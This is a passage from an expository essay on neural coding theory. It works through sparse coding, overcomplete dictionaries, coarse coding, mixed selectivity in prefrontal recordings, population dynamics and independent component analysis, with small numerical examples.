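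For the main experiment, Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first filtered the photographs to weaken the low frequencies and remove the very highest ones. They used log(1 + *x*²) as the penalty and updated the basis functions after every 100 patches. The basis functions settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

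The 192 functions can be overcomplete even though a patch has 256 pixels, because Olshausen and Field define the term by the input's "meaningful dimensions", and their filter removed some of these. If we treat every frequency above the filter's nominal cut-off as lost, about 123 of the 256 dimensions (48%) remain. This count is rough because the filter weakens high frequencies gradually.

Nearly all the learned functions were small, oriented patches of light and dark stripes at various positions and scales, apart from some broad low-frequency ones. Their bandwidth, the range of stripe widths to which a function responds, averaged 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for real simple cells. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice for simple cells. Both measures had a standard deviation of 0.5 across the learned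 functions. Olshausen and Field called the match reasonable.

A unit's basis function describes what the unit adds to the reconstruction, whereas experimenters map a receptive field by measuring responses to stimuli. Because the two can differ, Olshausen and Field also mapped their units' receptive fields with single spots of light. These fields closely resembled the basis functions but were somewhat smaller, since the sparseness penalty makes units more selective.

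Training also made the coefficients sparser. Their average entropy fell from 4.6 bits to 4.0, and their kurtosis rose from 7.0 to 20. The comparison used the same sparseness setting before and after training, which matters because the penalty produces some sparseness even with a random dictionary. The squared reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance, so the code was not lossless.

These results show that preserving information and encouraging sparseness are enough to produce functions much like simple cells' receptive fields, given a linear image model and natural scenes, but they don't establish that V1 uses this procedure. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that the model had yet to explain the behaviour of complex cells or other properties of simple cells, such as their preference for one direction of movement. In an encyclopedia article, Graham and Field add that the difficulty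 of defining the visual system's general goal is likely to hinder efforts to apply efficient coding to its later stages.

### Overcomplete dictionaries and explaining away

Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, considered dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions. Suppose a patch has only two pixels and the dictionary has three functions of length 1. One lights the first pixel, another the second, and the third both equally. A patch with both pixels at 1 is the sum of the first two functions, each with a coefficient of 1. It is also the third function alone, with a coefficient of 1.41. Infinitely many mixtures of these two descriptions also reproduce the patch exactly. The squared error is zero for all of them, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the sum of absolute coefficients is 2 for the first description and 1.41 for the second.

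The extra functions can be useful even though they make the description ambiguous. In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski argue that overcomplete dictionaries allow a better approximation of how the data are distributed. However, a unit can no longer compute its coefficient just by filtering the image, because the coefficient also depends on what other units already represent.

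Two basis functions are enough to show the effect. Suppose φ₁ and φ₂ both have length 1 and an overlap of 0.8, and the image is exactly φ₁. Filtering gives a response of 1 for the first unit and 0.8 for the second. If we used these responses as coefficients, the reconstruction would be φ₁ + 0.8φ₂ instead of φ₁.

Now choose the coefficients that minimize half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of their absolute values. The calculation takes three steps:

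1. Suppose that the second coefficient is zero. The best value for the first is then its filter response minus the penalty of 0.1, which gives 0.9.
2. The first unit now accounts for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the second unit's filter response, leaving 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08.
3. Activating the second unit would reduce the error by less than it would add to the penalty, because 0.08 is below 0.1. Its coefficient therefore stays at zero.

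The objective function, which the model minimizes, is 0.095 for this solution and 0.5 for the raw filter responses. It is 0.1 for the exact description, with coefficients of 1 and 0, so the penalty makes the reconstruction slightly too faint. Researchers call this competition explaining away, because one active element accounts for part of the input and suppresses other elements that could account for the same part.

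Two further images show that the suppression depends on what else is present.

| Image | Filter responses | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 1 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0 |
| 0.8φ₂ | 0.64 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.7 |
| φ₁ + φ₂ | 1.8 and 1.8 | 0.94 and 0.94 |

The second unit has the same filter response, 0.8, to the first two images. Its coefficient is zero for the first image, because another unit explains that image better, and 0.7 for the second. When the image contains both functions, both units are active.

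The image is still a linear sum of the basis functions, but the coefficients are not a linear function of the image. Olshausen and Field suggested that this could explain weak non-linearities in the responses of real simple cells. According to *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, it also leads to predictions about how units should interact when an animal views naturalistic stimuli, and researchers can test these predictions with recordings.

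### What the penalty assumes about independence

The cost also has a probabilistic interpretation, which George Harpur pointed out to Olshausen and Field. Imagine that nature produces each image by drawing the coefficients at random, adding up the weighted basis functions, and adding some noise with a bell-shaped distribution. If each coefficient comes independently from a distribution proportional to e^(−β*S*(*a*)), where β is a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability of an image and its coefficients is:

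−log P(I, a) = (squared error)/(2σ_N²) + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ) + constant

Here σ_N² is the variance of the noise. Multiplying by 2σ_N² gives the original cost, with λ = 2σ_N²β and the scaling constant absorbed into *S*. Minimizing the cost for an image therefore finds its most probable coefficients. The penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the image. The penalty |*x*| corresponds to an exponential prior and log(1 + *x*²) to a Cauchy prior, which has especially heavy tails.

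This prior assumes that each coefficient is sparse and that the coefficients are independent, two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The shape of *S* makes each coefficient sparse. Adding a separate penalty for each coefficient makes them independent, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. Olshausen's tutorial slides list "factorial" (independent) and "sparse" as separate properties of the prior.

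As in other codes, sparseness and independence can each occur without the other. For example, penalizing the square of each coefficient would give independent coefficients with bell-shaped distributions, which are not sparse.

Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from the independence assumption. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The “Independent Components” of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, looked for a factorial code of natural scenes and obtained filters that respond to edges. Olshausen showed that Bell and Sejnowski's earlier ICA algorithm solves the same statistical problem as sparse coding, but with no noise and as many basis functions as inputs. Each image then has only one exact description, which filters can compute without competition between units. Because both methods produce edge-like functions, the resemblance of these functions to simple cells does not show whether the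 brain aims for sparseness, independence or something that produces both.

An independent prior also does not make the units fire independently when the algorithm describes an image. Expanding the squared error produces the term 2*C*₁₂*a*₁*a*₂, which makes the best value of each coefficient depend on the other whenever their basis functions overlap. In the example above, the second unit is silent because the first is active, and one could calculate the second coefficient from only the image and the first coefficient.

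The prior treats the causes of images as independent, but if two causes usually occur together across many images, such as neighbouring segments of a long contour, their coefficients may also be dependent. Olshausen gave natural images as an example where a linear code may not make the coefficients independent. He suggested changing the prior to include dependencies between coefficients, and later researchers tested how strong these are.

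Olshausen and Field nevertheless claimed in their 1996 paper that their code has "a higher degree of statistical independence" among its outputs. The fall in average entropy from 4.6 to 4.0 bits lends this some support. Over 192 coefficients, the sum of the separate entropies fell by about 115 bits, and if the joint entropy stayed the same, dependence must have fallen by that amount. But they did not report the joint entropy, and because their code was lossy, some of the fall could reflect lost information rather than reduced dependence.

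### What the units stand for

The model's objective penalizes pixel errors and activity, but has no term for whether someone can describe a basis function in words. In the tests on artificial images, the algorithm found pixels, gratings or Gabor functions because Olshausen and Field had built the images from them. If they had used a sparse selection of meaningless speckle patterns instead, those patterns would have been equally good candidates for the dictionary. People can call many of the functions learned from photographs edge detectors, but they choose that label after looking at the results.

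A unit with an edge-like basis function can represent two different things. A positive coefficient can represent an edge with its light side on the left, and a negative one the same edge with its light side on the right. Firing rates cannot be negative, so a brain would need another way to represent the reversed edge, such as a second neuron. Many edges in a scene also have no particular meaning on their own. The model explains why edge-like elements are efficient for representing images, but it does not require each one to correspond to an object or a concept.

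Descriptions of sparse coding have often joined these properties. Field's 1987 paper quotes Barlow's proposal that vision uses "a sparse selection of reliable and nonredundant (i.e., independent) elements", so independence was part of the aim from the start. In his 2001 lecture notes, *Visual Systems*, Olshausen puts Barlow's redundancy reduction and Field's sparse coding under the heading of minimum entropy coding. That grouping is reasonable as history, but it can suggest that a sparse code is automatically independent.

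*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, which predates the 1996 model, describes units that are independent of one another and also filter "abstract concepts" out of the input. Independent units do not necessarily represent such concepts, as Barlow's fibre for "A and B differ" illustrates. The elements of the 1996 model are features only in the sense that they are patterns useful for reconstructing images. The same distinction between abstract concepts and useful patterns applies to sparse autoencoders, which make a similar trade-off between reconstruction and sparseness on the activations of language models.

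## The view that meaning and computation lie in populations of neurons

A third tradition in neuroscience focuses on the pattern of activity across many neurons. The strongest version of this view is that one neuron's activity has no meaning apart from what other neurons are doing. Researchers who hold weaker versions accept that single neurons carry information but look for computation in groups of neurons.

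The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed an early version of this view in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He described "cell assemblies", diffuse groups of cells that can act briefly as a closed system and help activate other groups. One cell could belong to several assemblies and so take part in several computations. In 2019, Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues showed that stimulating as few as two neurons in such a group could reactivate the rest and produce the associated behaviour without the usual visual stimulus. This suggests that groups can act as units, but it also shows that a couple of cells can have considerable influence.

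### Memory and generalization in distributed patterns

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described how artificial networks could use such patterns as memories. In their account, learning adjusts the connections so that a pattern becomes stable, and switching on part of it later causes the network to fill in the rest. The network stores no copy of the pattern while the memory is inactive. People can similarly retrieve a name from the partial description "an actor, intelligent, a politician", even if one of the clues is wrong.

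A network generalizes between concepts because they share units. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from all the units active for chimpanzees change. Gorillas activate many of the same units, so the network will also tend to predict that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections mainly change the connections from units that all apes share. The remaining association with onions comes from the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

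A local code also needs a spare unit with the right connections for each new concept. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million. With a distributed code, the network only has to make a new pattern stable on its existing units.

Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for very different kinds of things, with distributed patterns inside each module, rather than every unit taking part in everything. They admitted that a local code in which activity spreads to related units is hard to distinguish from a distributed code, because activating a concept switches on many units in both. The main difference is that the local code keeps one unit as a "handle" for the concept.

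### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues' most surprising argument is that broadly tuned units that overlap can locate a stimulus more precisely than narrowly tuned ones. Suppose that 100 binary units encode the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1. They measure accuracy by counting how many different patterns the units produce as the dot moves along a straight line across the square.

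If each unit covers one cell of a 10 × 10 grid, the dot produces only 10 patterns as it crosses. If each unit instead covers a circle of radius *r*, placed at random, the pattern changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a circle. The dot's path cuts every circle whose centre lies within *r* of it, which is about 100 × 2*r* circles, and each adds two changes. Ignoring the edges of the square, a radius of 0.1 gives about 40 patterns and a radius of 0.2 gives about 80. With a radius of 0.2, about 13 units are active at once on average. Each active unit on its own gives little information about the dot's position, but the circles of all the active units overlap only in a small region.

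For *n* units and a stimulus that varies along *k* dimensions, the accuracy *a* follows this rule:

a ∝ n r^(k−1)

In a plane, doubling the radius of the receptive fields doubles the accuracy. An edge segment in three-dimensional space has six dimensions, including its position and orientation, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. With only one dimension, the radius does not affect the accuracy. Hinton and colleagues therefore suggested that the large receptive fields of some visual neurons may help to pinpoint a feature, whereas many researchers saw them as a step towards disregarding its position.

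The argument fails when several stimuli are close together. If two dots are 0.1 apart and the radius is 0.2, about 69% of the circles that contain one dot also contain the other. Many different arrangements of dots then produce nearly the same pattern. As a rule of thumb, the diameter of the zones should be about the same as the distance between stimuli that are present together. For these two dots, that means a radius of 0.05, which reduces the accuracy from about 80 patterns to 20. Coarse coding therefore works only when few things of the same type occur near one another, which is a kind of sparseness in the world.

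Nearby stimuli activate similar sets of units, so they tend to have similar effects on the other units that receive the signals. This is usually fine for positions in space, but it is a problem if two neighbouring stimuli require opposite responses.

Real neurons are also noisy, which gives another reason to combine many of them. If each of *N* neurons with the same tuning has noise of variance σ², and the noise of any two has a correlation of *c*, the variance of their average is:

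σ² [c + (1 − c)/N]

Averaging 100 neurons reduces the noise variance to 1% of its original value if their noise is independent, but only to 10.9% if the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between neurons. At that correlation, no number of neurons can reduce the variance below 10%, which ten independent neurons would achieve. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*, explain that neurons with varied tuning can partly escape this limit. The most important factor is whether the shared noise resembles the change in activity that a slightly different stimulus would cause, because averaging cannot remove that kind of noise.

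Panzeri and colleagues also question whether large populations are always necessary. Researchers often estimate how information grows with population size by averaging over random groups of recorded neurons, and the estimate usually rises steadily. But a small, well-chosen subset may contain almost all the information in the recording, in which case larger random groups carry more information mainly because they are more likely to include those neurons.

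### Why a population needs mixed neurons

A broadly tuned neuron responds to a wide range of stimuli. A neuron can also respond to several different variables, such as an object and the rule an animal is following, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue in *Why neurons mix* that mixed selectivity greatly increases the number of responses that other neurons can learn to make.

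Hinton and colleagues had given an example of the underlying problem. In a language of three-letter strings, "wig" and "leg" are words, but "weg" and "lig" are not. Suppose that each letter in each position has its own unit, and that a decision unit adds up weighted signals from these units and fires above a threshold. The two words together use the same letters in the same positions as the two non-words, so whatever the weights, the total signal for the words equals the total for the non-words. The decision unit therefore cannot fire for both words without also firing for at least one non-word.

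This is the exclusive-or problem, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds. Let *x* and *y* each be 0 or 1. No weighted sum *ax* + *by* + *c* can compute the answer. Its values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c*, and so do its values for (1, 0) and (0, 1), but exclusive-or needs the first pair to add up to 0 and the second pair to add up to 2.

Adding a unit that is active only when *x* and *y* are both 1 solves the problem. This unit's activity is the product *xy*, and the answer is *x* + *y* − 2*xy*.

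| x | y | Unit for the product, xy | x + y − 2xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Geometry helps explain why Fusi and colleagues care about dimensionality. With three neurons, each of the four combinations of *x* and *y* is a point in three-dimensional space. If the third neuron carries only *x*, only *y* or a weighted sum of the two, the four points lie on a plane. A weighted sum with a threshold can then produce 14 of the 16 ways to sort the points into two classes, all except the exclusive-or and its reverse. If the third neuron carries the product of *x* and *y*, the points form the corners of a tetrahedron, and all 16 are possible.

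The benefit therefore comes from *nonlinear* mixed selectivity, in which the response to a combination differs from the sum of the responses to its parts. A neuron that fires at a rate of 2*x* + 3*y* mixes two variables but adds no dimension. Neurons also have to mix variables in different ways, since a thousand copies of the same mixture add only one dimension.

The advantage grows with the number of values. If two variables have *k* values each, neurons that each respond to one variable can produce at most 2*k* − 1 dimensions, counting one for the overall level of activity, out of a possible *k*², one for each combination of values. With ten values, that is 19 out of 100. The specialized neurons may still contain all the information, but a simple readout cannot use it for every task.

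### Recordings from the prefrontal cortex

Much of the evidence comes from the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain important for planning and flexible behaviour. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled neurons there. Fusi and colleagues point out that if each neuron had one job, a monkey could learn only two or three tasks before running out of neurons.

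In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues tested the idea on recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two different objects in sequence, from a set of four, and had to remember them and their order during a delay. In recognition trials, it then saw a second sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In recall trials, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it had seen earlier, in their original order. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks, there were 24 conditions.

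Many neurons responded to combinations. One fired most when object C came first, and more strongly in recognition trials than in recall trials. The researchers also added noise to the data so that no neuron's average response differed between the tasks, and could still decode the task from the population. This is possible because a neuron can respond more strongly in one task for some objects and in the other task for others. Its average response is then the same for both tasks, but together with other neurons it helps to identify the condition.

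Rigotti and colleagues could not measure dimensionality just by counting the directions in which the data varied, because noise adds directions of its own. They asked instead how many ways of sorting the conditions into two classes a weighted sum could learn. They trained the readout on some trials and tested it on others, so that sorting by chance noise would fail. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to sort 24 conditions. If the readout could learn *N*c of them, the estimated dimensionality was:

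d = log₂ N_c

The estimated number of dimensions rose as the researchers included more neurons and levelled off near the maximum of 24. Simulated neurons that each responded to one variable produced fewer than eight dimensions. To estimate results for larger populations, the researchers created extra neurons by relabelling the objects in the data from recorded ones. They also combined neurons from different recording sessions, so the data lacked any noise those neurons would have shared. They reported that this shared noise made little difference to decoding, but an estimate of 24 dimensions still describes a partly reconstructed population.

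A local code could also reach 24 dimensions, with one neuron for each condition. A neuron that fires only for "C, then A, in the recall task" is an extreme case of nonlinear mixing, so high dimensionality alone is not evidence against grandmother cells. Rigotti and colleagues rejected a local code as the explanation because activity was rather dense and the most selective responses contributed little to the result.

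The researchers linked dimensionality to behaviour by comparing the monkeys' correct and error trials in the recall task. Across the 121 neurons with enough error trials, dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The researchers could decode both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had not simply failed to see or remember them. The difference in dimensionality disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of the responses, but not when they removed the linear part.

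Experiments on mice support the same conclusion. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), the rewarded direction depended on the exclusive-or of an earlier cue and a later one. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each cell carried 86% less information about this combination on error trials than on correct trials. The mice completed both kinds of trials with similar timing, so a general loss of engagement is a less likely explanation. However, both studies found a correlation, and something else, such as a fluctuation in the animal's internal state, could have weakened the mixed responses and caused the mistakes.

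### What a mixed neuron means

Fusi and colleagues write that the activity of a single mixed neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself". This goes further than the exclusive-or argument requires. The product unit in the table is a nonlinear mixture, yet it has a clear meaning, "both". Many real neurons are much harder to describe, but the argument for high dimensionality depends on responses being nonlinear and varied. A neuron can meet those conditions and still have a describable meaning.

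Whether a neuron counts as selective also depends on how researchers define the variables. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, note that researchers may call a neuron selective if it encodes position, even though position has horizontal and vertical components. They may call it mixed if it encodes position and context, because those seem to be different kinds of things. This resembles Plaut and McClelland's question about what counts as one thing. Vaccari and colleagues add that a neuron that looks selective in a simple task may respond to other variables in a more complex one.

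Neurons seem to differ in how much they mix variables. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports prefrontal neurons that responded only to a number or only to a decision, and others that responded to several variables. In recordings from one person's parietal cortex, which Vaccari and colleagues review, different groups of cells represented different body parts, but within each group the responses to other variables were mixed at random. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a preprint that compares many brain areas, found that neurons fell into distinct categories only in a few primary sensory areas, but that a weighted sum of neurons' activity could separate conditions almost as well as possible in every region.

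High dimensionality also has drawbacks, because a readout trained on a few examples can fit irrelevant variation. If the task is only to judge which ear hears the louder sound, it is better to keep only the difference in loudness. Fusi and colleagues therefore expect the brain to reduce dimensions that don't matter and then expand the rest. Sparseness can help with this balance, and evidence for mixing is not evidence against it. According to Panzeri and colleagues, responses that are both sparse and nonlinearly mixed can separate different stimuli well and still respond reliably to noisy versions of the same one.

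### Population dynamics

In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues observed that each neuron in the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, tended to fire most for arm movements in one direction. They predicted the direction of a movement by drawing an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, scaling it by the neuron's firing rate and adding up the arrows. The prediction depends on many neurons, but each neuron still has its own meaning, a direction of movement.

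Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, questioned whether motor cortex represents such properties of movements at all. They suggested that earlier theories had relied on an analogy with V1, where activity represents patterns of light, and observed that single motor neurons respond in strikingly complex ways. They instead treated the population as a dynamical system, in which the current state largely determines the next one. According to the Simons Foundation (2020), researchers had proposed this idea as early as 1992, but testing it required recordings from many neurons.

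The simplest version is a rotation. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be two patterns of activity across the population, measured relative to their averages. They change according to:

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁

The point (*x*₁, *x*₂) then moves around a circle at a speed set by ω. Activity before the movement sets the starting point, which differs between reaches, but the rule is the same for all reaches. Suppose one neuron's firing follows *x*₁, reach A starts at (1, 0), and reach B starts at (0, 1).

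| Part of a full turn | Reach A | Reach B | Reach with the higher firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | A |
| One quarter | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | A |
| One half | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | B |
| Three quarters | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | B |

An experimenter who recorded only this neuron would conclude that it prefers reach A early and reach B later. On the dynamical view, this changing preference is a by-product of the trajectory, and the neuron has no stable label such as "leftward".

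Churchland and colleagues looked for rotations in recordings of monkeys by first reducing the activity to its six main patterns. They then used jPCA, which finds the plane within those six dimensions where rotation is strongest. The population state rotated similarly for different reaches, usually for less than one full cycle. This was unexpected because a reach, unlike walking, is not a rhythmic movement.

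Critics wanted to know which neural firing patterns produced these rotations. If one group of neurons reliably peaks before another, for example, plotting the second group's activity against the first's will trace part of a loop. The loop correctly matches the timing, but it does not establish that the first group's activity caused the second's. Researchers later found that rotations were also weak or absent when monkeys grasped objects, although single neurons had similarly varied responses. Rotation therefore seems to be a feature of some movements, and the broader claim that motor cortex is a dynamical system needs other support.

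Supporters have extended the approach beyond movement. In *Towards the neural population doctrine*, Saxena and Cunningham (2019) cite findings on shared variability, decoding, dynamics and artificial networks, and describe a trend towards treating populations as the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. In *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, Ebitz and Hayden (2021) judge this doctrine to be "drawing level" with the single-neuron doctrine. They organize it around five concepts, the first of which is the state space, another name for the space of a population's activation vectors.

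### Evidence that individual neurons still matter

There is no obvious reason to treat some axes of a state space as special. Suppose that one neuron encodes colour, *c*, and another encodes shape, *s*. Replacing them with neurons that encode (*c* + *s*)/√2 and (*c* − *s*)/√2 only rotates the axes by 45 degrees. This preserves the distances between points and everything a weighted sum can decode. If only these properties mattered, evolution and learning could have produced any rotation, and we would learn little from the tuning of single neurons.

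Khosla and colleagues (2024), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether the tuning of individual neurons matters by comparing it across brains and across artificial networks. In both vision and hearing, certain axes recurred more consistently than would be expected if the axes were rotated arbitrarily. Two populations can therefore contain the same information and still differ in important ways in how their neurons are tuned. This supports studying single neurons, but it doesn't show that each has one meaning, because an axis that recurs across brains need not have a simple meaning.

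Higgins and colleagues (2021) offered more direct evidence for interpretable axes. They trained an artificial network to compress pictures of faces while encouraging its internal units to vary separately. Some units represented recognizable properties, such as age or the direction of the head. The researchers also found single neurons in a face-selective area of monkey cortex whose responses closely matched those of single units. Such matches would be unlikely if every neuron responded to an arbitrary mixture of properties. The comparison covered only faces, so the same neurons may also respond to other things.

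In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) describe an intermediate case. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area, while monkeys viewed natural images. They then trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses and used the predictions to search more than a million images for those that would excite or suppress that neuron most. Many neurons had a high baseline firing rate, and each of these fired above its baseline in response to one visual feature and below it in response to a different one.

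Such a neuron has two features but may still have one interpretable axis, because its firing varies roughly linearly between them. A high baseline also lets a neuron represent the negative coefficients in Olshausen and Field's model, which would otherwise need a second neuron. But these conclusions depend partly on the networks' predictions, which were accurate enough to include 98% of the V1 neurons but only 52% of the V4 neurons.

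### When neurons should mix

Theories of efficient coding suggest when neurons should separate variables and when they should combine them. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) shows that, because firing rates cannot be negative and firing uses energy, the best code for independent variables gives each variable its own neurons.

For example, let *x* and *y* both range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. A neuron that encodes *x* alone needs a baseline of 1 to keep its firing rate from becoming negative, and so does a neuron for *y*. The two neurons could instead encode the rotated pair, (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2. If every combination of *x* and *y* occurs, each of these values can fall to −√2, so each neuron needs a baseline of √2. We can measure energy by the average squared firing rate, which is the variance plus the square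 of the baseline. The total variance is the same for both pairs, but the baselines add 2 units of energy for the separate neurons and 4 for the mixed ones.

Now suppose that *x* and *y* are never extreme together, so that |*x*| + |*y*| never exceeds 1. Each mixed neuron then needs a baseline of only 0.71, and the two together add 1 unit of energy. The separate neurons still add 2, so mixing now uses less energy.

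Dorrell and colleagues (2024) generalize this in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity*. Independent variables can take every combination of their possible values, but so can strongly correlated ones. If most triangles are red but blue triangles and red squares sometimes occur, the optimal code may still use separate neurons for colour and shape. In this theory, statistical independence is sufficient for separate neurons but not necessary. *Complete or Sparse* reached a similar conclusion for sparse variables. Both papers describe an optimal code, and whether brains come close to it is an empirical question.

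These theories are compatible with the exclusive-or argument because they address a different problem. The energy calculation assumes that the rest of the brain needs to recover *x* and *y* themselves. If it instead needs to respond to combinations of them, some neurons have to mix them nonlinearly. We would therefore expect more neurons that represent variables separately in early sensory areas and more that mix them in the prefrontal cortex. This broadly fits the comparison of brain areas in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*.

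### Separating mixed responses in brain recordings

If a neuron's response is a mixture, researchers can try to separate its components. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method called DUNL that does this with a type of sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct data from a few active elements. DUNL assumes that each event, such as a cue or a reward, adds a brief pulse of activity with a characteristic shape. It learns these shapes and estimates when each pulse occurred and how strong it was. Most of the strengths are zero because few events happen at any moment.

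One application of DUNL was to dopamine neurons, which respond to both the salience of a stimulus (how noticeable it is) and its value. Suppose, in an invented example, that each unit of salience adds 4, 1 and 0 to a neuron's firing rate over three successive moments, and each unit of value adds 0, 2 and 2. A stimulus with a salience of 1 and a value of 0.5 then produces 4, 2, 1, while one with the same salience and a value of 2 produces 4, 5, 4. The average firing rate combines the two influences, but both can be recovered because their timing differs. DUNL separated salience from value in this way for single neurons on single trials, whereas principal components analysis captures trends across the whole dataset.

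The result shows that some mixed responses can be separated into parts with recognizable meanings. But people supplied the labels, and Ba asks whether the components are the true ones. DUNL separates pulses within a single neuron's activity over time, so it does not show that directions in the state space of a whole population each have one meaning.

Nonlinear mixing makes that harder to show. If a neuron follows *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, we can't write its response as a part that depends on *x* plus a part that depends on *y*, so the dictionary needs another element for "both". In the prefrontal recordings, eight dimensions would be enough for the first object, the second object, the task and the overall level of activity. The other sixteen depend on combinations. We could give each combination its own element and say that the element has a single meaning, but the dictionary would then be close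 to a local code with one element for each experimental condition. A different experiment would produce a different set of elements.

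## Whether the causes of natural images are statistically independent

Any method that separates a mixture into its parts has to assume something about them. The sparse coding model of 1996 assumes that the parts are rarely active and vary independently. Barlow had wanted independence so that an animal could work out how often to expect parts to occur together by chance. *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons* calls independence "the most essential assumption" of such models. Later measurements showed that this assumption does not hold for natural images.

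### How independent component analysis works

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for linear filters whose outputs depend on one another as little as possible. The measure of dependence is the multi-information, which is the sum of the outputs' separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

I = Σᵢ H(aᵢ) − H(a₁, …, aₙ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the output of filter *i* and *H* stands for entropy.

Many ICA algorithms begin by whitening the data, which removes all correlations and gives every output the same variance. Many sets of filters can do this, because any rotation of whitened outputs is also white. The algorithm then looks for the rotation with the lowest multi-information. Rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so this means minimizing the sum of the outputs' separate entropies. For a given variance, the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy, so ICA in effect looks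 for the least Gaussian outputs.

Suppose two independent sources each have a variance of 1 and the sharply peaked distribution that corresponds to the penalty |*x*|. Their kurtosis is 6, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two mixtures that are still uncorrelated, but each has a kurtosis of 4.5, and their squares have a correlation of 0.43. Undoing the rotation brings the kurtosis back to 6 and the correlation of the squares to zero. If both sources were Gaussian, every rotation would have the same joint distribution, and ICA could not find the original pair.

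Bell and Sejnowski reached the same goal by a different method. They passed each filter's output through an S-shaped function with a limited range and adjusted the filters to maximize the joint entropy of the results. Joint entropy is the sum of the separate entropies minus the multi-information, so maximizing it spreads each output across its range and discourages dependence between outputs. They obtained their edge filters by applying this method to natural scenes.

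ICA and sparse coding are closely related. In *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications*, Bowren (2021) considers sparse coding with orthogonal basis functions. Because these functions do not overlap, their units don't compete, and each coefficient is the filter response moved towards zero by the penalty. Bowren describes this as roughly equivalent to ICA with noise. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* also treats the two methods as one family, but notes that Ringach found important differences between ICA components and the receptive fields of simple cells in macaques.

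ICA returns the most independent outputs it can find, even if no linear filters would make the outputs fully independent. The edge-like filters it learns from natural images are therefore no evidence that those images have independent components.

### Uncorrelated outputs that vary together in size

In 2001, Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli reported that the sizes of uncorrelated filter outputs still vary together. *Higher-order Image Structure*, a set of lecture slides by Lewicki, shows the pattern for two filters. One filter's output averages zero regardless of the other's output, but its values spread more widely as the other's output gets larger. This happens in a wide variety of natural images and sounds, even when the filters are orthogonal, do not overlap, or come from a set optimized for independence.

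A shared scale can produce this pattern. Let *s* be 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two coefficients are:

a₁ = s z₁ and a₂ = s z₂

Their correlation is zero, because the sign of one gives no information about the sign of the other. Their squares are correlated:

1. The average of each square is the average of *s*², which is (1 + 9)/2 = 5.
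2. The average product of the squares is the average of *s*⁴, which is (1 + 81)/2 = 41. The covariance is therefore 41 − 5² = 16.
3. The fourth power of *z* has an average of 3, so the variance of each square is 3 × 41 − 25 = 98.
4. The correlation of the squares is 16/98, or about 0.16.

If we observe *a*₁ = 0, the scale is probably 1, and the standard deviation of *a*₂ is about 1.7. If we instead observe *a*₁ = 4, the scale is almost certainly 3, and the standard deviation of *a*₂ is about 3.

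In images, the scale might be local contrast, which is high across a patch of sunlit bark and low across a patch of sky. Dividing each output by an estimate of the scale would remove much of the dependence, and some models of the visual cortex include such a division.

The example also shows that sparse-looking outputs need not come from sparse, independent causes. Each coefficient has a kurtosis of 4.9, well above the Gaussian value of 3, although *z*₁ and *z*₂ are Gaussian. The mixture of two scales produces the peak and the heavy tails. Rotating the pair changes neither the kurtosis nor the dependence, so ICA cannot find a rotation that makes the coefficients more independent.

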